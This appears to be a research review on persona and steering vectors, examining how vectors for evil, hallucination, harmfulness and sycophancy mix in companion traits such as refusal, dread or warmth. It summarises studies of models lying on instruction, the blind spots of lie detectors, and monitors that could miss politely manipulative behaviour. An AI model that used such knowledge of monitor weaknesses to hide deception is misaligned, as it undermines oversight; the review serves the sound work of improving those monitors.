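Many models do agree to play an evil assistant. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reprints some of the system prompts used for this. One includes the instruction "Show malice in your answers", and another includes an instruction to prioritise cruelty. But people who mean harm often have good reason to hide it, and a reply that politely gives a user subtly bad advice would hardly follow these prompts.

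*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how models play villains. The researchers had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models then marked each place where the performance didn't fit the character's profile. Performances of heroes such as Jean Valjean averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62, so the models had trouble even with characters who are merely selfish.

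For a scene in which a scheming queen wants to get into a rival king's tower, GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. Yi and colleagues conclude that models often replace manipulation with shallow aggression, and they suspect safety training is the cause.

Their numbers support this less clearly than their examples do. Among villains, hypocritical and deceitful characters got some of the largest deductions, at 3.55 and 3.54, but manipulative villains got 3.39, slightly less than loyal heroes at 3.43. They also didn't compare the models with human writers, who might find villains harder too, and newer models may play roles better. So it's fairly well supported that these models played villains worse than heroes, but much less certain that they usually turned the villains into stock characters.

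*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes evil as "shallow and ubiquitous online" to explain why its vector forms so early in training. A model that learned evil from such text could easily write a caricature when asked for an evil response.

A caricature can still be useful because a stock villain recommends hurting people, and the vector probably includes some of that tendency. The vector should work best on a model that has become openly hostile, and may well miss one that manipulates people patiently and politely.

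### Invented facts and ordinary hallucinations

A hallucination vector usually comes from a model with instructions to make things up. In one question, Zeng and colleagues ask for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. With those instructions, a model will describe the paper in detail, even if it would normally say that it knows of no such paper.

Ordinary hallucinations happen without any such instruction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define them as wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. They then rephrase the question and vary the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints, to separate two types:

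- In a **semantic illusion**, at least one version gets the right answer, so the model can access the fact but didn't use it. People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know that it was Noah.
- In a **confabulation**, no version gets the right answer or an expression of doubt. The model probably never learned the fact or can't retrieve it.

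About ten rephrasings gave nearly the same labels as thirty. Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing methods and found that attempts to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Detection methods flagged open expressions of doubt more often than the confident errors they were supposed to catch.

Inventing a fact on request is different from answering by association or not knowing the answer. A model that writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may be following an instruction to lie, may have picked a city that it strongly associates with Australia, or may never have learned the capital. Only the lie depends on the instruction, and a model that reliably avoids the right answer must have some information about what it is.

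Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for this difference inside Llama 3.1 8B. When they told the model to lie, it began forming the lie at the formatting tokens just before its response, where it combined the subject of the question with the instruction. It didn't use these tokens the same way when telling the truth. Disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the model's usual error rate on such questions.

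So lying on request seems to require some components that the remaining errors don't. But the experiment used questions the model rarely got wrong, which left few ordinary errors to study. Disabling the same heads on much harder questions would show whether they also contribute to hallucinations.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. When a false answer comes from a learned association, as Sydney might, its activations overlap with those of correct answers, and existing detectors struggle to separate them. A model can also hallucinate even though it encodes what it needs to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) studies prompts that can cause this, including one written in the voice of a hesitant user.

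A vector made from invented facts could still detect some real hallucinations. In the negative responses the model will often admit ignorance, while the positive ones sound confident, so the vector probably includes confidence, which ordinary hallucinations also have. But correct answers sound confident too, so a monitor that relied on confidence would raise many false alarms.

The vector may also include obedience to the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in lie detectors. They tested eight earlier detectors on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. Many failed, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same character's system prompt.

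In another test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the detectors had to compare "(13)" with "[11]". The right answer breaks the formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it, so a detector that tracks whether the model followed the instruction ranks the wrong answer above the right one. In two similar tests, truth conflicted with the likelihood of the text in one and with a character's private belief in the other. Every earlier detector failed at least one of the three tests.

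von Klinski and colleagues point out that several of these detectors came from data in which the system prompt alone gave away the label. Persona vectors have the same weakness.

All this concerns lies more than hallucinations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) warns that earlier honesty benchmarks often fail to separate a lack of knowledge from deception. A direct test on hallucinations would sort a model's errors by Kim and colleagues' method, then compare the hallucination vector's scores for confabulations, semantic illusions, correct answers and facts invented on request. The vector in *Neural Transparency* did not work well even for the easier task of ranking prompts by how much hallucination they asked for.

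The mismatch may matter less if the goal is to steer the model toward fabrication. When Luikham added a vector from instructed fabrication to scenarios without such an instruction, the average fabrication score rose from 6.2 to 84.8. A vector from spontaneous fabrication raised it only to 45.9. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations, so its vector has a larger effect.

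Reducing hallucination is harder. Subtracting a vector may stop a model from making things up on purpose, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. When a model confabulates because it lacks a fact, the best outcome is that it admits it doesn't know.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

A vector for harmfulness has a similar problem. Researchers can make one by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, but models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In an invented example, the first number in each activation stands for recognising harm and the second for refusing. The usual contrast gives $v$ = (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), which combines the two.

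| Request and response | Activation | Score on $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Harmful, answered | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Harmless, answered | (0, 0) | 0 |

The vector separates the first and last rows perfectly, but gives the two middle rows the same score. A monitor using it couldn't tell a model that is helping with something dangerous from one that is being overcautious.

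*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these middle cases to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in the model's activations. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

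The researchers also steered with separate vectors for harmfulness and refusal. They gave the model harmless requests and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether these could cause harm. The harmfulness vector changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal vector mostly left it at "No".

A reader of the post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether answering "No" here counts as refusing. The researchers replied that their refusal vector may work shallowly, by promoting words typical of refusals. These include "No", so the vector might have produced that answer whatever the model's judgement was. The harmfulness vector's result doesn't have this problem, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a typical refusal. Later work such as *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

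More varied data could make the mixture worse. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction may differ between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Suppose for simplicity that four kinds of risk have perpendicular harmfulness directions of length 1 and share one refusal direction of length 1. Averaging them leaves the refusal part at length 1 but shrinks the harmfulness part to $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. A researcher who added more kinds of harm to get a more general harmfulness vector would then get one that mostly represents refusal.

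Persona vectors avoid the most obvious form of this problem because both sets of responses answer the same questions. But if some refusals to play an evil character stay in the positive set, the "evil" vector will contain refusal too. The distinction between harm and refusal also affects how to interpret a change in a model's behaviour. Preference training made it harder to bring out evil behaviour in OLMo by steering, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* notes that this fits with harm and refusal lying along different axes. The model may have become more likely to decline while its representation of harm stayed much the same.

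## How can a misconception be detected or reduced?

Zhao and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The same approach works for other traits. If a trait usually occurs with another feature, you can find texts that contain only one of the two and check which one the vector tracks. But someone has to think of the other feature first, so other tests are useful too.

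| Test | What a bad result suggests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score natural texts that people have labelled | The vector doesn't match what people mean | Companions that also go with the trait in natural text |
| Use a judge from another model family | The first judge had a quirk of its own | Errors that both judges make, or that come from a shared rubric |
| Vary the trait and a companion separately | The vector follows the companion | Companions that nobody tried |
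| Build the vector from several sources | At least one source adds something else | Anything that all the sources add |
| Compare with random vectors of equal length | The effect comes from disturbing the model | Which meaningful direction causes the effect |

### Labels from people and from other models

Natural examples are texts that nobody wrote to show the trait, such as real conversations in which a user insisted on a false claim. If people label the model's replies, a researcher can check whether the projections agree with the labels. This is the most important test for a monitor because it is closest to the monitor's actual job. Luikham's classifiers learned from acted deception and missed most spontaneous fabrications, which shows that a test on instructed examples can miss a large problem.

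*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compared a model's average activation on lines spoken by 256 fictional characters with vectors for 385 traits, then checked the resulting profiles against people's ratings of the same characters. The median correlation was 0.33. About 7% of the characters had a negative correlation on a selected set of 195 traits, which the paper attributes solely to the vectors following how a character talks. For example, Little John's blunt lines come out as cold even though people see him as a warm companion. This could be a misconception about warmth, but the people rating Little John presumably also knew what he does in the story, and someone who had read only his lines might find him cold too.

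People can also label the responses that go into a vector. In the same study, four annotators saw 100 of the model's responses and chose which end of a trait scale each one expressed. Among the responses that the judge's filter kept, 79% matched the intended end, 15% were ambiguous and 6% matched the opposite end. This is reassuring about the method overall but is weak evidence about any one trait, because the responses were spread across ten traits. Even if all ten responses for a trait were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 26%. The annotators also couldn't report that a cruel response was theatrical as well. AlignEZ's reward-model check has the same limit, since it counts bad pairs without showing what they have in common.

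Changing the judge takes less work, but it adds little if the new judge gets the old rubric, as happened when Feng and colleagues compared judges from three companies. It would be more useful to give a second judge the user's own definition instead of the pipeline's, and to ask it what else distinguishes the positive responses from the negative ones.

### Separating the trait from its companions

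In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) made CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some setting. The letter A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. On new questions with the same letter assignments, steering moved the model strongly towards the intended answer, by 4.63 in log-likelihood difference.

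They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which meaning each letter stood for. Under the five other assignments of meanings to letters, the push towards the original letter was still between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Most of the apparent concept of social norms was therefore a preference for a letter. On another dataset of moral judgements, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. The original test can't be used to distinguish vectors that mostly follow the letter from vectors that mostly follow the meaning.

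With persona vectors, the unintended feature captured along with the trait is more likely to be a manner of responding than an answer letter. For example, a vector meant to capture agreement may also capture praise. A researcher can check for this by projecting responses that show one without the other onto the vector, or by steering with the vector and scoring the text for several qualities. Feng and colleagues used the second method for two traits. They held an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" one, which changed agreeableness by 13 points but extraversion by only 2.

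Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested vectors for six occupations, chosen to include close neighbours such as a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. Steering Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%. The effect was at least partly specific to the intended role, rather than just a more professional tone. When the researchers scored every answer on the rubrics for the other five occupations, those scores fell slightly on average. A judge that didn't know the intended role picked it out of the six for 36.9% of the steered answers, compared with 17.0% of the unsteered ones.

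These results still depend on one judge model. In the only human check, one of the researchers agreed with the judge on 77.6% of 50 pairs of answers. But the design would suit persona vectors well. For sycophancy, the neighbouring rubrics could cover praise, warmth, enthusiasm and general agreeableness.

### Several sources and random vectors

Suppose two sources of examples give the vectors $a\,t + b\,m_1$ and $a\,t + b\,m_2$, where $t$ is the trait and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the unwanted parts. If all three directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the vectors is

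$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

A low similarity therefore reveals a problem. Averaging the two vectors reduces it, because the unwanted part shrinks from $b$ to $b/\sqrt{2}$. But if both sources add the same unwanted part, so that $m_1 = m_2$, the similarity is 1 and averaging changes nothing.

The sources should therefore differ as much as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) builds vectors for the same concepts from either text or images. The text pairs are short sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the image pairs show the same scene with only the concept changed. A quirk of wording is unlikely to have a counterpart in the images. Repeating the persona-vector pipeline is a much weaker check, because a model that misunderstands a role will probably misunderstand it in every run. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated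 their extraction 30 times and got nearly the same vectors for each role every time, which rules out sampling noise but not a misconception.

They also compared vectors from questions inside a role's own field with vectors from questions outside it. In Qwen, the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. If the vectors contained only what is specific to each role, those for unrelated roles shouldn't have a similarity as high as 0.37. Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along one direction common to all six roles. This direction may represent playing any role at all, but the researchers didn't identify what it represents.

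Subtracting this common part is a possible remedy. On Qwen, the remainder alone raised the success rate by 16.9 points, compared with 22.8 for the whole vector and 4.4 for the common part. The two parts had different lengths, so these figures don't measure their importance exactly, but most of the useful effect seems to come from the role-specific part. Someone with persona vectors for dozens of traits could do the same subtraction with almost no extra work.

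Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of equal length tests whether its direction matters at all. In the occupation study, random vectors had no clear effect on the success rate, unlike in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. Outperforming a random vector is weak evidence of what a steering vector represents, because a vector for praise would do so too. A stricter test is to compare it with a vector of the same length for a trait that is likely to accompany the intended one.

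### Comparing many traits with human impressions

People have stable ideas about which traits go together. They expect a kind person to be forgiving, for example. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tests whether a model's trait vectors have the same structure.

The human data include 77 million ratings from an online quiz in which volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated how closely the ratings correlated across 2,000 characters. For the model data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described what characters at each end of a scale would do in everyday situations. The difference in means between the two ends gave a vector for each scale, and the researchers calculated the similarity of each pair of vectors.

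The 385 scales form 73,920 pairs, each with a human value and a model value. The human and model values had a correlation of 0.77, or 0.71 without pairs from groups of near-synonyms. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each scale, using only the pairs that include it. The median of these correlations was 0.80, but a few were below zero. The lowest were mostly for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Coke versus Pepsi.

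Part of this agreement comes from human judgment, because the system prompts named characters whom people had rated high or low on the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning. When the prompts gave only the trait's name, as in an ordinary persona vector, the correlation was 0.64 on a matched set of 220 traits, compared with 0.78 for the full prompts.

The correlation is still high either way, and chance can't explain it. But it doesn't show that any particular vector is right. Each trait is in only 384 of the 73,920 pairs, about half a percent, so a badly wrong vector would hardly change the overall figure.

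A trait's own correlation isn't enough to detect a misconception either. Suppose a model matches people perfectly, except that its "sycophantic" vector is really the vector for "warm". If warmth and sycophancy relate to the other traits in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two patterns, the sycophancy vector would score 0.9, better than the median trait. This happens because the comparison is based on how a trait relates to other traits, and a companion trait usually relates to them in much the same way.

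Traits like evil pose a further problem because the ratings describe people's impressions of fictional characters. A vector for a stock villain could match those ratings very well.

Naming characters can also reduce a misconception, because it lets existing human ratings influence the examples. It also helped with refusals. Given only the trait's name, the model failed to produce enough good examples of the harmful end for 18 of 54 morally loaded traits. Naming the character as well as the trait reduced that number to zero.

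### Asking the model what its vector means

A model might be able to suggest companions that nobody has thought of. Researchers have tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the usual persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They steered the model with each vector and collected its responses. They then taught the model a new word for each set of responses by adjusting only that word's embedding. After that, they stopped steering and asked the model what the new words meant.

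The word for the evil vector turned out to mean something like existential dread, with only a hint of evil. The model explained the word for the sycophancy vector mainly as warmth and the word for the hallucination vector as mysticism.

A model's explanation of its own vector isn't reliable evidence by itself, so the researchers tested it. They prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil, and projected the responses onto the evil vector. These responses had projections about as high as the steered ones, but the judge gave them an average evil score of only 19, compared with 93 for the steered responses. A monitor based on this vector would flag gloomy writing. Responses meant to be warm but not sycophantic also had high projections on the sycophancy vector, but their sycophancy score fell from 89 to 55.

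The sycophancy score of 55 is harder to interpret because the warm responses may still have deferred to the user somewhat, or the judge may count warmth as sycophancy. The hallucination score didn't drop much.

The evil vector seems to respond to both evil and dread, since responses that were evil but not dreadful had projections almost as high as the dreadful ones. When the researchers taught the model a word using the original evil examples instead of the steered responses, the word simply meant evil. The dread in the model's explanation may therefore come partly from what steering does to the text. The projections of the dreadful responses don't have this problem, since they involved no steering. However, those responses were also very melodramatic, so cheerful melodrama would be a useful control.

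This evidence comes from only one model and three traits, but the approach deserves more use. It revealed a specific association with the evil vector that ordinary steering scores had missed, and the follow-up test required only a new system prompt.

### Changing who writes the prompts

One possible remedy is to have a different model write the contrasting system prompts. Feng and colleagues tried four writers and used the resulting vectors to steer Llama 3 8B. The scores are out of 10 because each adds two ratings out of 5, one for each end of a personality dimension.

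| Writer of the prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 1 billion | 8.93 |

Simple prompting scored 8.39, and even the smallest writer beat it. Feng and colleagues therefore seem right to conclude that the method doesn't depend on one proprietary model. But the choice of writer matters, because the smallest one's advantage over prompting was less than half of the best one's.

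The similar scores don't rule out a misconception. The judge rated only how strongly the text showed the trait, so two vectors with different unwanted parts could score the same. Even if the vectors were nearly identical, the writers might share a misconception, especially since three of the four belong to the same family.

Another limitation of the experiment is that Llama wrote all the responses. If Llama plays a nervous character as a stammering one, new system prompts may not help. Comparing the directions of the four vectors would at least show how much the system prompts affect them. Testing for Llama's own misconceptions would require responses from another model or from people.

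When a companion is known, it's better to balance it deliberately. For sycophancy, the positive examples could be warm and deferential and the negative ones warm and frank. Besides using balanced pairs, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* averages only over the words that matter for the concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues balance their data after collecting it, by matching each positive activation with the most similar negative one. This can cancel differences in topic, but it can't remove theatricality if every evil response is theatrical and no negative response is.

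### AntiPaSTO: one word and no written responses

*AntiPaSTO* avoids written responses altogether. Its training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", followed by the same text. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and stop before it writes anything. The activations at the last token are about 95% the same, and the small remaining difference should reflect the difference between an honest and a dishonest continuation.
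2. Train an adapter, a small set of adjustable numbers that modify the model's weights. At setting +1 it should move this difference one way, and at −1 the opposite way. Penalties keep the text coherent and the effects in order.
3. Use a small validation set to find out which setting makes the model more honest, since training can come out either way round.

AntiPaSTO does not average over responses such as villains' monologues or long apologies, and it uses no judge to filter them. The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO had a steering score of 31.2, compared with 4.5 for simple prompting and 13.0 for prompts that another model had written specially for the task.

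The score rewards correct changes to answers about honesty and penalises changes to unrelated answers, and it gives more weight to answers the model was sure of. The raw percentages are much less impressive:

| Gemma-3-1B | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty answers that changed | 29.9% | 10.0% |
| Honesty answers that changed in the wrong direction | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Control answers that changed | 47.0% | 13.4% |

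The control questions covered maths and arbitrary preferences, such as a favourite colour. AntiPaSTO changed three times as many honesty answers as prompting did, but also 3.5 times as many control answers. On this evidence, it is stronger than prompting but no more selective. In OLMo-3-7B, moving from −1 to +1 shifted an arbitrary preference twice as much as it shifted the answers about honesty, so the adapter clearly encodes something other than honesty.

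The results also depend on the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. The standard deviation was about 5 to 7 points over three seeds for honesty, and 15.1 for friendliness, where the average score was only 12.8. Larger models needed a search over settings, and choosing the best run requires a trusted way to score the runs, which may mean using labels even if training doesn't need them.

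AntiPaSTO removes the errors that come from how a model writes its examples, but a word chosen by a person, such as "honest", still calls up the model's own concept of honesty. If the model associates honesty with bluntness, the activations after "You are honest" will probably reflect bluntness too. The prompt also instructs the model to play a role, and instructed deception differs from spontaneous deception.

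The validation set only determines the steering vector's sign. With a little more labelled data, it could also test what the vector represents.

### What a small labelled set could do

Consider again the invented sycophancy vector (1, 2), which gives praise twice the weight of deference. Suppose people label 100 natural replies for both qualities, with 25 replies for each combination of present and absent. On this vector, deference raises the score by 0.45 on average and praise raises it by 1.79. If scores within each combination have a standard deviation of 1, each of these differences has a standard error of

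$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 0.2$$

A hundred labels are enough to show that the vector mostly tracks praise, because the check estimates only a couple of numbers, regardless of how many dimensions the activations have.

Making a new vector from the labels is harder because it means estimating thousands of numbers. For example, suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within groups, and the true difference in means has length 10. With 50 examples on each side, the estimated vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.62 with the true one. Reaching 0.9 would take about 350 on each side. Real activations can be much easier than this, as Li and colleagues' success with 40 samples suggests. It's worth trying the labelled data alone first, because if that works, the self-written examples are unnecessary.

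Otherwise, the labels can correct the self-written vector along one known companion. Let $\hat m$ be a vector for praise, which the model's own texts can supply. Let $D$ be the average activation of the labelled replies with praise minus the average of those without it, with deference equally common in both groups. The corrected vector is

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot D}{\hat m \cdot D}\,\hat m$$

By construction $v' \cdot D = 0$, so praise no longer changes the average score. In the example, $v$ = (1, 2), $\hat m$ = (0, 1) and $D$ = (0, 2), so the fraction is 4/2 = 2 and $v' = v - 2\hat m$ = (1, 0), which is pure deference. The labels only determine how much of $\hat m$ to subtract, so a small set can be enough. Some labels should be held back to test the result, because $\hat m$ may carry a misconception of its own.

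This correction is meant for monitoring and may be wrong for steering. If deference and praise overlap with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the formula gives $v' = t - 0.5\,m$. This vector does not respond to praise when used as a monitor, but adding it to the model would reduce praise while increasing deference. A better method for steering would be to try different amounts of $\hat m$ and have people rate the steered text, until the ratings show that deference changes and praise does not.

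No published study seems to have corrected a self-written vector with a small set of human labels. The closest work is on corrupted datasets. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, started with 800 good pairs for each of six behaviours, such as power seeking, and replaced or altered a growing share of them. Steering still mostly worked when 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad. Random sentences and swapped labels shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Pairs for a different behaviour did change its direction, and steering then also brought out that other behaviour.

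They also tried a robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of the group. It needs no labels and usually repaired most of the damage, but it was unreliable when the intended and intruding behaviours had similar vectors, as sycophancy and warmth could easily have. It also depends on most examples being good. If a model misunderstands a trait in nearly every response, the misunderstanding is at the centre, and the few accurate examples lose weight.
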